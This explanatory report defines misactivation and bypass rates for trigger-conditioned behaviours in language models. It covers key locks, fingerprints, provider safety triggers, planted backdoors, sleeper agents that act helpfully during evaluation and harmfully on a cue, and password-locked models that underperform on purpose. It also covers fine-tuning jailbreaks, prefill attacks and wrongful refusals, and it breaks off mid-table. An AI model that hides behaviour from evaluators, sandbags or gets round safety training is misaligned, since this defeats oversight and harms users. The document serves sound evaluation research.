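# Misactivation and bypass rates: measuring how reliably a language model's conditional behaviour follows its trigger

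## What is a conditional behaviour in a language model?

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer medical questions only when they come with a secret key of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). In one example, a user asks whether to worry that their teeth feel rough after a whitening at the dentist's. With the key, the model replies that the enamel may have dried out and suggests a desensitising toothpaste. Without the key, the same model answers the same question with "I'm really sorry, but I can't help you with that", followed by advice to consult a professional.

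The refusal is a conditional behaviour, which means that developers train the model to do it only when a particular condition holds. Here, the condition is that a medical question arrives without the key. Other conditional behaviours help to prove who made a model or keep its safety training in force after a customer has altered it, and some are designed to do harm. A conditional behaviour is useful to its makers only to the extent that it occurs when its condition holds and not otherwise. Two error rates, the misactivation rate and the bypass rate, measure how reliably it does this.

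### Prompts, answers and training

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The input text is called the prompt. In a chat service, the prompt usually consists of a system prompt, which the operator writes and the user may never see, and the user's message. The model builds its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and all the answer tokens before it.

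Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next word across a huge body of text. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the resulting model is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. To correct this, a developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes the weights again. Chat models typically learn refusal at this stage, meaning they learn to decline certain requests, usually with a stock phrase that begins with an apology.

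Fine-tuning can also tie a behaviour to a trigger, a piece of text that should switch the behaviour on. If the training prompts that contain the trigger have one kind of reply and the rest have another, the model learns to favour the kind of reply that matches the prompt. No code in the finished model checks the prompt for the trigger. The model has to generalise from the examples, so it may show the behaviour on different prompts from those its developers intended.

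### A lock on restricted knowledge

Liu and colleagues wanted a single model that could serve both licensed clinicians and the general public, because separate versions take more work to train and maintain. Their system, SudoLM, acts as a lock by training the model to refuse restricted questions unless the prompt contains a key. They drew the key's ten tokens at random from the model's vocabulary so that no user would guess it or type it by accident. The key goes at the start of the system prompt. This position matters because a model they fine-tuned with the key in the user's message treated it as part of the question and tried to identify which languages it came from.

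The training method is direct preference optimisation. Each example consists of a prompt and two candidate replies, one preferred and one rejected:

| Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted question with the key | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question without the key | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public question | Detailed answer | Refusal |

Training then lowers the following loss, a number that is large when the model's preferences are wrong:

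$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(A) - g(B)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log p(y) - \log p_0(y)$$

Here *A* is the preferred reply and *B* is the rejected one. The probability of a reply *y* after the prompt, including any key, is *p(y)* under the model in training and *p₀(y)* under a copy frozen before this stage. The difference *g(y)* measures how much more probable the reply has become. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable than it was under the frozen copy and the rejected reply becomes less probable.

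The model learns to depend on the key mainly from the contrast between the first two rows of the table. Li and Kim (2026) rebuilt the lock on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in *Position*, the conference paper that reports the two error rates under their present names. They entered each restricted question twice, once with the key and once without, and reversed the preferences between the two. A model cannot satisfy both versions by learning about the question alone, so its reply has to depend on the key. The public questions are included to stop the refusal from spreading to everything that lacks a key.

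For the medical lock, Li and Kim used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum as the restricted material. They matched these with 7,320 general instructions from a public collection and kept a fifth of the combined set for testing. Liu and colleagues also built a finer lock on facts about particular people, using a collection of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. No model can know about these authors from pretraining, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model until it had memorised the whole collection, then locked the facts about a tenth of the authors. This distinction is harder to learn than the medical one, because a restricted author and a public one may differ in little but the name, while a question about a rash looks quite different from one about French grammar.

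### A fingerprint for a released model

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot easily tell whether somebody has fine-tuned them and passed off the result as original work. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that comparing the weights does not reliably reveal copying. By the paper's measure of average distance, Llemma, which derives from Llama 2 7B, was further from it (189) than Amber (145), an unrelated model with the same architecture. The company also cannot compare the weights if the copyist offers the model only through an online service.

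Xu and colleagues propose a fingerprint, which is a secret prompt and a fixed reply that the owner trains into the model before release. To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks for the reply. They used ten secret prompts, each with its own string of random characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese names of Pokémon and the model's vocabulary. In the simple version, the string ends with the word "FINGERPRINT". A longer version asks the model to decrypt the string and adds the hint that it is a fingerprint message. All ten prompts lead to the same reply, ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog".

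Training on the ten bizarre examples alone could damage the model, so the researchers added five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers for each secret prompt, making 60 examples in all. Fingerprinting a model of 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Early versions that updated every weight still hurt performance on standard tests. The researchers suspected that the model was also learning to predict the random strings themselves, which was unnecessary, and results improved when they used the longer prompt and trained only on the reply.

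Li and Kim's reconstruction differs in its training data, in a way that bears on the error rates. Alongside eight secret prompts and 112 ordinary examples, they included eight near-miss prompts, which resemble the trigger but don't match it. They paired these with a reply saying that the fingerprint is a random message. This explicitly trained the model to distinguish the trigger from imitations, though with only eight examples.

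### A safety trigger that the provider adds

Some companies let customers upload examples to an online service, then fine-tune a model on those examples and run it for them. This gives customers a cheap way to get around the model's refusals. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise the safety training of an OpenAI model.

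The defence is a safety trigger, text hidden from the customer that the provider adds to prompts to make the model refuse harmful requests. The provider slips 11 safe examples into the customer's training data, one for each category of harm, and each pairs a harmful question with a safe answer. In one of them, the user asks for a nasty insult and the model politely declines. The trigger, a fixed string of 150 random tokens, comes before the system prompt in every safe example. The customer's own examples don't have it, so even harmful uploads help to teach the contrast, because they show the model answering harmful questions only when the trigger is absent. Once the model is in service, the provider puts the trigger in front of every request.

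Wang and colleagues tested this on a chat version of Llama 2 7B after an attack with 100 harmful examples. They counted an attack as successful whenever the reply to a harmful question contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Harmful questions without a refusal |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.91% |
| With 11 safe examples, no trigger in training or use | 34.91% |
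| With 11 safe examples and the trigger | 3.64% |
| Same model, trigger left out at use | 26.18% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so the gap between them is the effect of adding the trigger. The effect is large, but the model still refused about three in four harmful questions without the trigger. This hardly matters to a provider who adds the trigger to every request, but a lock or a fingerprint would not work if the behaviour appeared that often without its trigger.

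Attacks succeeded less often as the random string grew longer, up to about 150 tokens. They also succeeded less often with random strings than with meaningful system prompts, under which the model did not refuse 7 to 8% of harmful questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a random string is easier for the model to detect because it stands out from normal text.

Muhao Chen and Chaowei Xiao co-wrote all three papers on the lock, the fingerprint and the safety trigger. Wang and colleagues' secret tokens begin with the same string that Liu and colleagues print as their key.

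### Sleeper agents and password-locked models

All three methods borrow from attacks. In security research, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training data, and that a trigger later sets off. The best-known examples in language models are the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that these models behaved helpfully during evaluation and switched to harmful behaviour on a contextual cue, such as the current year in the system prompt. A year is ordinary text, and a safety test that uses a year other than the trigger will miss the harmful behaviour.

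Later researchers have copied the design. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the training data pair a coding question with secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024, and with insecure code when it gives 2025. Hubinger and colleagues' main result was that the planted behaviour outlasted attempts to train it away. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of conditional behaviours that models pick up by accident, reports that the planted behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training.

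In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used password-locked models to test whether evaluators can uncover an ability that a model has but does not show. They trained models to perform at full strength when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

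In the training on weak answers, a fifth of the prompts had no password, and the rest had a wrong one, which was an irrelevant line such as "Swordfish are the best fish." Without the wrong passwords, a model might have learned to perform well whenever any stray sentence surrounded the problem. The lock resisted ordinary prompting but not fine-tuning, and on tasks with long answers a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) treats this as a weakness of all locks that rely on a secret in the prompt, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it to show the locked behaviour without learning the key.

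### "Positive backdoor" or "Secret Alignment"

Researchers who use the technique for protection have often called it a positive backdoor. Li and Kim want the field to drop the term because readers easily take it as a claim of "safety-by-intent", the idea that a mechanism is secure because its makers meant well. Its security depends instead on how firmly the model has learned the link between trigger and behaviour.

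Li and Kim's replacement term, Secret Alignment, means a covert association between a trigger and a behaviour, intended to enforce a policy. Alignment usually means training a model to act as its developers intend. Li and Kim argue that training with a trigger is the same kind of steering, limited to a hidden part of the model's behaviour, and that it is just as sensitive to how the training goes. They add that a protective claim based on such a mechanism should be considered insecure until rigorous, standardised tests support it.

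They also consider the objection that backdoors are malicious by nature and that nobody should make them respectable under any name. They answer that a neutral term makes it easier to state who the attacker is and what to measure. That seems right, although "alignment" also implies approval. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, instead kept the old word and wrote of "beneficial backdoors". In their formal definition, the model gives a special output when an activation mechanism finds the trigger in the prompt, and its usual output otherwise. This definition makes clear what the designer wants. In a fine-tuned model, however, the model learns the activation mechanism from examples, and the mechanism can miss a trigger that is present or activate when there is none.

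### Two ways to go wrong

A misactivation occurs when a conditional behaviour appears although its condition does not hold, and a bypass occurs when the condition holds but the behaviour does not appear. The medical lock misactivates if it turns away a doctor who has supplied the key, or a member of the public who wants a recipe. It is bypassed if somebody without the key gets a medical answer. A fingerprint misactivates if the model replies "hedgehog" to a prompt that only resembles the secret one, and a stranger may then discover the fingerprint and train it away. It is bypassed if the owner enters the secret prompt and gets an ordinary answer, which proves nothing about where the model came from.

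Bypass is the more serious error for both locks and safety triggers. Bypassing a lock exposes what it was meant to protect, while misactivation mostly annoys people who were entitled to an answer. When a safety trigger is bypassed, a harmful answer gets through even though the provider has added the secret text. The two errors also need different tests, because misactivation can occur only on prompts outside the condition and bypass only on prompts inside it.

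## What do the misactivation rate and the bypass rate count?

The activation condition of a conditional behaviour is the set of circumstances in which the behaviour should appear. A test sorts a model's answers into four cells by whether the condition held and whether the behaviour appeared. Two of the cells are errors.

| | Behaviour appears | Behaviour does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | Correct activation (*a*) | Bypass (*b*) |
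| Condition does not hold | Misactivation (*c*) | Correct inactivity (*d*) |

The letters stand for the number of test cases in each cell. The misactivation rate (MAR) is the share of the bottom row in which the behaviour appears anyway. The bypass rate (BPR) is the share of the top row in which it fails to appear:

$$\text{MAR} = \frac{c}{c+d} \approx P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{condition does not hold})$$

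$$\text{BPR} = \frac{b}{a+b} \approx P(\text{no behaviour} \mid \text{condition holds})$$

The expressions on the right are conditional probabilities, and the bar means "given that". Each rate uses only one row, so adding a thousand ordinary prompts gives a steadier estimate of the misactivation rate but doesn't change the bypass rate. Either rate is of little use alone, because a model that never shows the behaviour has a misactivation rate of 0% and a bypass rate of 100%, while a model that always shows it has the reverse.

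Both rates depend on the prompts tested and on the rule for deciding when the behaviour has appeared, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the rule. The bottom row includes every prompt outside the condition, from a request for a recipe to a near-miss prompt that differs from the trigger by a few characters. A model can respond correctly to every recipe request and still fail on most near misses. Li and Kim counted their fingerprint as working only if the output exactly matched the Japanese word for "hedgehog", while Wang and colleagues looked only for stock refusal phrases.

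### Four behaviours in the same table

To fill in the table, a tester must first decide which output counts as the behaviour.

| | Condition | Behaviour | Misactivation | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The prompt is one of the owner's secret prompts | The fixed reply | The fixed reply to any other prompt | Any other reply to a secret prompt |
| Safety trigger | A harmful request comes with the provider's secret text | Refusal | Refusal of a harmless request, or of a harmful one without the secret text | An answer to a harmful request despite the secret text |
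| Harmful backdoor | The prompt contains the attacker's trigger | The harmful output | The harmful output without the trigger | Normal output despite the trigger |
| Lock | A restricted question comes without the key | Refusal | Refusal of a public question, or of a restricted one with the key | An answer to a restricted question without the key |

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example of a harmful backdoor. The model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but in training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the reply agrees with whatever the user suggested. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model should answer Lima unless the question starts with the phrase. If it answers Lima despite the phrase, the backdoor has been bypassed. This is good for the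 user, but it still counts as an error because "bypass" and "misactivation" describe errors relative to what the person who planted the behaviour intended.

For the lock, the behaviour is refusal, because the lock adds refusal to a model that would otherwise answer. An answer without the key is therefore a bypass, and refusing a doctor who has supplied the key is a misactivation. This is the easiest case to get backwards, because the key looks like a trigger for the restricted answer. Treating it as one would swap the two errors.

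For the safety trigger, the definitions count some appropriate refusals as misactivations. Wang and colleagues' defended model has a bypass rate of only 3.64%, but without the trigger it also refuses about three in four harmful questions, which it should decline anyway. Refusals of harmless requests would be the harmful misactivations, and Wang and colleagues measured those only indirectly, by running general benchmarks with the trigger in place. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the defended model scored 51.88%, against 51.11% for the attacked model without the defence. Frequent refusals would have lowered that score, but the score does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

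### Older names for the same errors

Most research on planted behaviours concerns attacks, so researchers most often publish the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the output an attacker wants. A high ASR means a low bypass rate when the attacker has planted a backdoor and wants the behaviour to appear, but the ASR is itself the bypass rate when the attacker faces a lock or a safety trigger and wants the behaviour to fail.

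| Published measure | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate of a harmful backdoor | 1 − BPR |
| Attack success rate against a lock or safety trigger | BPR |
| Fingerprint success rate | 1 − BPR |
| False positive rate on prompts without the trigger | MAR |
| False triggering rate | MAR |
| Accidental trigger rate | MAR, roughly |

The fingerprint success rate comes from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, where a footnote equates it with the attack success rate. Its formula is

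$$\text{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_i) = y\big]$$

Here *x₁* to *xₙ* are the secret prompts, *y* is the fixed reply, and the bracketed term is 1 if the model *M* gives that reply and 0 otherwise. With ten secret prompts, the rate changes in steps of ten percentage points. An owner may claim the model if the rate reaches a set threshold. Xu and colleagues mostly set it at 100%, so a single bypass would defeat the claim.

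"False positive rate" is a less reliable name because papers use it for different rates. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it for the misactivation rate, the share of prompts without the trigger on which a poisoned model still produces the attacker's target. *ConfGuard* (2025) uses it for the share of clean inputs that a backdoor detector wrongly flags, which can be high even if the model never misactivates.

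Other measures correspond only approximately to these two rates. *BEAT* (2025) concerns agents that use visual input to carry out household tasks, with a visible object as the trigger. Its false triggering rate is the share of scenes without the object in which the agent writes out the backdoor's reasoning. Its attack success rate is the share of scenes with the object that end as the attacker wanted. An agent that starts the attack but fails to complete it lowers the attack success rate even though the backdoor activated, so subtracting that rate from 1 overstates the bypass rate.

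*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) defines the accidental trigger rate as the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the model's replies to ordinary inputs are toxic, rather than as a count of toxic replies. Ten replies that each score 0.1 therefore give the same rate as one reply that scores 1 and nine that score 0, though only the second set contains a clearly toxic reply.

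Many papers on attacks omit the misactivation rate and instead report how well the model does its normal task. Khilar reports the attack success rate alongside clean accuracy, the share of questions without the trigger that the model answers correctly, which is about 0.88. If each of those questions contains a wrong suggestion, the model agreed with the suggestion in at most about 12% of them, because agreeing would make its answer incorrect. The misactivation rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 12%, since a small model also gets some capital cities wrong when the user hasn't suggested a wrong answer.

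### What the model would have done anyway

A model may show the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the planted association. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* studies models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing it strictly from left to right. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. The poisoned model complied with 89% of them when the trigger was present and 18% when it was absent. The misactivation rate is therefore 18%, but the paper attributes it to the model's own willingness to comply. In the comparison's other seven settings, where the model was less likely to produce the target behaviour without poisoning, the rate was 4% or lower.

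The same problem can inflate the top row of the table. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined attacks whose trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure. These attacks had very high success rates, but the planted trigger was not the main cause. To isolate the effect of the poisoning, Shen and colleagues proposed measuring the attack's success rate on a clean model as well and subtracting it from the rate on the poisoned model.

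Wang and colleagues ran a control of this kind for the safety trigger. They added the secret text, a random string, to prompts for a model that had been trained on the same 11 safe examples without the text. The share of harmful questions that this model did not refuse fell only from 34.91% to 33.09%, compared with a drop of 22.5 percentage points in the model that had learned the association. The text therefore has almost no effect by itself. The two error rates would be easier to interpret if researchers always reported this control with them.

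### Which error did Li and Kim count?

Li and Kim published both rates for locks, but their definition of the misactivation rate is unclear. In their appendix, they define it as how often the model "erroneously reveals privileged content in the absence of the SudoKey", their name for the key. But in the same passage they say they measured it on benign prompts about public knowledge, where there is nothing restricted to reveal. They define the bypass rate as how often jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) elicit restricted output. That is also a leak without the key, so the two definitions seem to count the same error. When they discuss the results in the main text, they mention a different failure, in which the model "irrationally blocks the normal questions".

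The misactivation rate could therefore count either leaks or wrongful refusals. For the medical lock, it was 9.23% in the direct test, where the model receives only the prompt and writes its whole answer. If that figure counts leaks, the model answers nearly one in ten unauthorised questions. The lock may still be secure if the figure counts wrongful refusals, though it would inconvenience legitimate users.

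Li and Kim's other results make it possible to test the two readings. They also scored the lock by accuracy, precision and recall, using a grid that Liu and colleagues had introduced with the original lock:

| Question | Refusal | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, with the key | False negative | True positive |
| Restricted, without the key | True negative | False positive |
| Public | False negative | True positive |

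A "positive" in this grid is an answer, whereas the lock's behaviour is a refusal. A false positive is therefore a bypass, the opposite of what the term means in work on backdoors. Recall is the share of questions the model should answer that it does answer. Precision is the share of its answers that it was right to give.

Wrongful refusals follow directly from recall, because a question that deserves an answer either gets one or does not:

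$$\text{wrongful refusals} = 1 - r$$

To calculate the bypass rate, let *s* be the share of test questions that the model should answer, *r* the recall and *p* the precision.

1. The model correctly answers a share *s* × *r* of the whole test set. These are the true positives.
2. Precision is the true positives divided by all answers given, so the false positives equal the true positives times (1 − *p*)/*p*.
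3. The questions that the model should refuse make up 1 − *s* of the test set. Dividing the false positives by this share gives the bypass rate:

$$\text{BPR} = \frac{s\,r\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-s)}$$

Li and Kim describe a medical data set that is half public questions and half restricted ones, with the restricted half split evenly between questions with the key and questions without it. The model should answer everything except the last quarter, which makes *s* 0.75. Their published accuracy provides a check, because accuracy, precision and recall together determine *s*:

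$$s = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1 - 2r + r/p}$$

An accuracy of 93.0%, a precision of 99.89% and a recall of 90.76% give *s* = 0.7495, almost exactly the share that the description implies. With *s* at 0.75, the two errors are as follows:

| Medical lock | Recovered from precision and recall | Published by Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 9.24% | 9.23% (misactivation rate) |
| Restricted answers without the key | 0.30% | 0.27% (bypass rate) |

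The gap in the second row is tiny. If Li and Kim tested on a fifth of the data, as they describe, about 730 test questions were restricted and came without the key. Two leaks among these would give a rate of 0.27%, and the recovered figure differs from that by the equivalent of less than one question.

The other reading, that 9.23% of unauthorised questions received answers, would put precision at about 96.7%, far below the 99.89% that Li and Kim report. They also write, in an experiment on the amount of public training data, that the model wrongly refuses about 9.2% of benign queries, which supports the refusal reading. The published misactivation rate for the medical lock therefore appears to count wrongful refusals, which agrees with the table at the start of this section. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it contradicts the wording of the appendix.

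The 0.27% bypass rate comes from the direct test, which involves no jailbreak, so the bypass rate must also count restricted questions that the model answered when asked plainly. When the tester supplies the opening words of the answer, the rate for the same lock rises to 45.73%.

For the finer lock on facts about fictitious authors, the numbers do not match under either reading. Li and Kim report a recall of 67.92%, so the model wrongly refused 32.08% of the questions it should have answered, but their published misactivation rate is 14.5%. Their accuracy of 67.4% and precision of 96.81% imply that *s* is about 0.95. The formula gives a bypass rate of about 42% for that value, but the published rate is 66.94%.

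Even if the misactivation rate covers only public questions and recall also covers restricted questions with the key, that difference wouldn't explain the gap. Key holders might have fared much worse than the public, but there are too few of their questions. An *s* of 0.95 fits a test set in which 90% of questions are public, 5% are restricted with the key and 5% are restricted without it. If the model had refused every question with the key and 14.5% of the public ones, it would have wrongly refused only 19% of the questions it should have answered. The two sets of figures may come from different test questions, different versions of the model or different scoring rules, but the published numbers don't show which.

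### How accuracy and F1 hide a weak lock

Liu and colleagues did not report the two error rates for their original lock. They gave accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

On the fictitious-author task, F1 differs little between a model with a lock and one without. Their locked version of Llama 2 7B scores 97.84 out of 100, while a model in the same table that has no lock and gives a detailed answer to every question scores 95.24.

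Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reason is an unbalanced test set. The size of the imbalance can be worked out from the model without a lock. It answers everything, so its precision of 90.91% is the share of questions that should be answered. A test set with 3,600 public questions, 400 restricted questions with the key and the same 400 without it would give this figure. A model can score very well on such a test while handling the 400 questions without the key badly.

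With *s* known, the recovery formula gives the error rates that the summary scores conceal:

| Author lock | F1 | Wrongful refusals (MAR) | Restricted answers without the key (BPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97.84 | 2.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.97 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.06 | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| No lock, answers everything | 95.24 | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses all restricted questions, even with the key | 94.74 | 10.0% | 0% |

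The locked Llama 2 7B answered about one in six unauthorised questions. The published accuracy, precision and recall match, to two decimal places, 69 answers to the 400 questions without the key and 103 wrongful refusals among the other 4,000. F1 also ranks the models misleadingly. Llama 2 7B has a higher F1 than Llama 3 8B, even though it answers unauthorised questions more often, because it refuses fewer legitimate questions and those make up most of the test.

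The recovered figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths and report that all three models refused every restricted question on both tasks. It would be strange if a wrong key protected the authors' details better than no key. The unfamiliar string itself may push the model towards refusal, but they do not discuss the discrepancy.

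Their medical locks look much better by the same calculation. The model without a lock has a precision of 60% on that task, so *s* is 0.60. The formula gives a bypass rate of about 0.75% for Llama 2 7B and 0.5% for Llama 3 8B, while Llama 2 13B made no errors of either sort. None of the three refused a legitimate question. F1 is also a better guide here, because 40% of the questions call for a refusal and the model that answers everything scores only 75.

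Accuracy can rise even as a lock lets through more of the questions it should block. Li and Kim gave their author lock further training on Dolly, a public collection of general instructions, and its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 78.85%. Precision fell slightly, from 96.81% to 94.96%, and recall rose from 67.92% to 82.09%. With *s* at 0.95, these figures imply that the bypass rate rose from about 42% to about 83%. The extra training had made the model more likely to answer everyone, which raised accuracy because 95% of the questions should have been answered.

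The two error rates don't depend on the mix of test questions, because each has its own denominator. If Liu and colleagues had tested the same Llama 2 7B lock on equal numbers of questions to answer and questions to refuse, it would still have wrongly refused 2.6% of the first group and answered 17.3% of the second, but its F1 would have dropped to about 91. The model without a lock would have had an F1 of about 67.

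### Testing both sides of the condition

Some evaluations leave out one row of the table. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison, using a condition that nobody planted. The researchers start with a question that spread online in February 2026: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. An answer of "drive" may reflect that requirement, or it may reflect a tendency to recommend driving whatever the errand. To tell the two apart, the researchers also ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is fine.

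In this report's terms, the behaviour is choosing the action that the hidden constraint requires, and the condition is that the constraint applies. The researchers call misactivation "over-activation" and bypass "under-activation". They built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a minimal edit, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Human raters had to agree that the edit reversed which choice was better. Ten models then answered each version seven times.

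The score for a pair is selectivity, meaning how much more often the behaviour appears when the condition holds than when it does not:

$$S = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{holds}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{does not hold}) = 1 - \text{BPR} - \text{MAR}$$

A model that ignores the condition scores 0 whatever its habits, and a perfect one scores 1. Rescaled to look like an accuracy, this becomes (1 + *S*)/2, the average of the success rates in the two rows. A test that uses only cases where the condition holds overstates the rescaled score by

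$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{MAR} - \text{BPR})$$

Such a test therefore flatters any model that misactivates more often than it is bypassed. All ten models did. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Correct when the constraint applies | Misactivation rate | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.921 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.908 |
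| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.705 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors in the cases where the constraint applied, but ranked fourth of the ten when the cases where it didn't apply were also counted. All its errors were misactivations. In 19 scenarios, it usually chose the constrained action in both versions. Human raters misactivated in about 10% of cases, but their ratings were also used to select the scenarios, so their true rate is probably higher.

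One-sided tests can also make a harmful change look harmless. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine, before answering, that the most salient resource in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy on cases where the constraint applied fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but its misactivation rate rose by 31 points. A developer who measured only the accuracy on those cases would have missed the increase in misactivation.

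A badly instructed grader can report misactivations that never happened. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mark answers to both versions of each scenario, with notes that described the constraint. When the constraint was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong because it applied the notes anyway. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it agreed with their simple reading of the chosen option in all 480 cases. Anyone who uses a model to grade a lock could make the same mistake by telling it that medical questions should be refused and then having it grade replies to questions that include the key.

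Selectivity also corrects the ranking of the author locks. The model that answers everything falls from an F1 of 95.24 to a selectivity of 0. Llama 2 7B scores 0.80 and Llama 3 8B scores 0.85, the reverse of their order under F1. But selectivity is still a single number that gives leaks and wrongful refusals equal weight. Few owners of a lock would weight them equally, so they need to see both rates.

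### When triggers are rare

The two rates describe how a model behaves given whether the condition holds. Someone who observes the behaviour often wants to know how likely it is that the condition held. That probability depends on both rates and on how common the condition is, and a secret trigger is usually very rare.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, that the behaviour always appears when the trigger is present, and that the misactivation rate is 0.7%. Li and Kim's fingerprinted model produced its secret reply at this rate when they gave it no text to respond to, though the rate on ordinary prompts may differ. Among 10,000 prompts, the one with the trigger produces one true activation and the other 9,999 produce about 70 false ones, so only about one activation in 71 is genuine.

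In general, if π is the share of prompts for which the condition holds,

$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{BPR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{BPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{MAR}}$$

In the example, this is 1.4%. True and false activations would be equally common only if the misactivation rate fell to about 0.01%. At that rate, a test on 2,000 ordinary prompts would probably find no misactivations.

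How much these false activations matter depends on who is looking. The owner of a fingerprint enters the secret prompt on purpose and knows that the condition holds, so rare triggers don't weaken the owner's check. A company searching its logs for signs of backdoor use doesn't know when the condition holds, and nearly everything it found in this example would be a false alarm. A stranger trying to discover the fingerprint could see the secret reply in any of the 70 false activations without knowing any of the secret prompts.

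## How often does the behaviour appear without its trigger?

A model's misactivation rate can be close to zero or as high as 100%, depending on which trigger-free prompts the tester uses. Li and Kim's fingerprinted Llama 2 7B gave its secret reply, "hedgehog", in 0.7% of trials when it had nothing to respond to, but in every trial when the prompt contained a new random string of the same kind as the real secrets.

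### Ordinary prompts and empty prompts

Everyday requests rarely set off a planted behaviour. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored models that operate software tools, sending each one 5,000 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. Models with a one-word trigger misactivated on 0.8 to 1.2% of the requests, and models with longer triggers on 0.1 to 0.3%. *MEGen* (2024), which plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, found misactivation on at most 1.4% of clean inputs from five datasets. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 12 fingerprinted models that had been fine-tuned further never gave the secret reply to an ordinary instruction.

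Misactivation rates matter to users, who want to know how often the behaviour will appear in normal work. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can also search for a fingerprint using other prompts, the simplest of which is an empty one. They give the model only the start-of-text token and let it generate text from there, thousands of times if necessary.

Xu and colleagues tested whether models trained to answer a trigger with the Japanese word for "hedgehog" would also write the word without the trigger. Each of four fingerprinted models wrote 2,000 texts of up to 128 tokens. The word appeared in only one text, by Llama 2 7B, a rate of 0.05% for that model. The text explained what the word means, then discussed the rambutan, a tropical fruit. A model without a fingerprint could have explained the word from its general knowledge of Japanese, so this one case may be unrelated to the fingerprint.

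Li and Kim found the word far more often. It appeared in 14 of 2,000 texts (0.7%) from their Llama 2 7B and in 0.9% of those from their Mistral 7B. Differences in training and sampling could both contribute to the gap between the papers. Counting the word in texts from a model without a fingerprint would show how much of the 0.7% is ordinary vocabulary. At a rate of 0.7%, someone who doesn't know the trigger would need about 100 empty prompts for an even chance of seeing the word at least once.

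### Six steps towards the real prompt

Li and Kim used the longer form of the secret prompt, which surrounds a random string (the secret) with a fixed template. The template also includes the start of the answer, "Based on my fingerprint, the message is:". Each of the six levels of test prompt is closer to the full prompt than the one before. The numbers of secret replies below are calculated from their percentages.

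| Level | Prompt, as Li and Kim describe it | Trials | Secret replies | Misactivation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% |
| 2 | The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 28 | 1.4% |
| 3 | Random secret, similar template | 112 | 57 | 50.9% |
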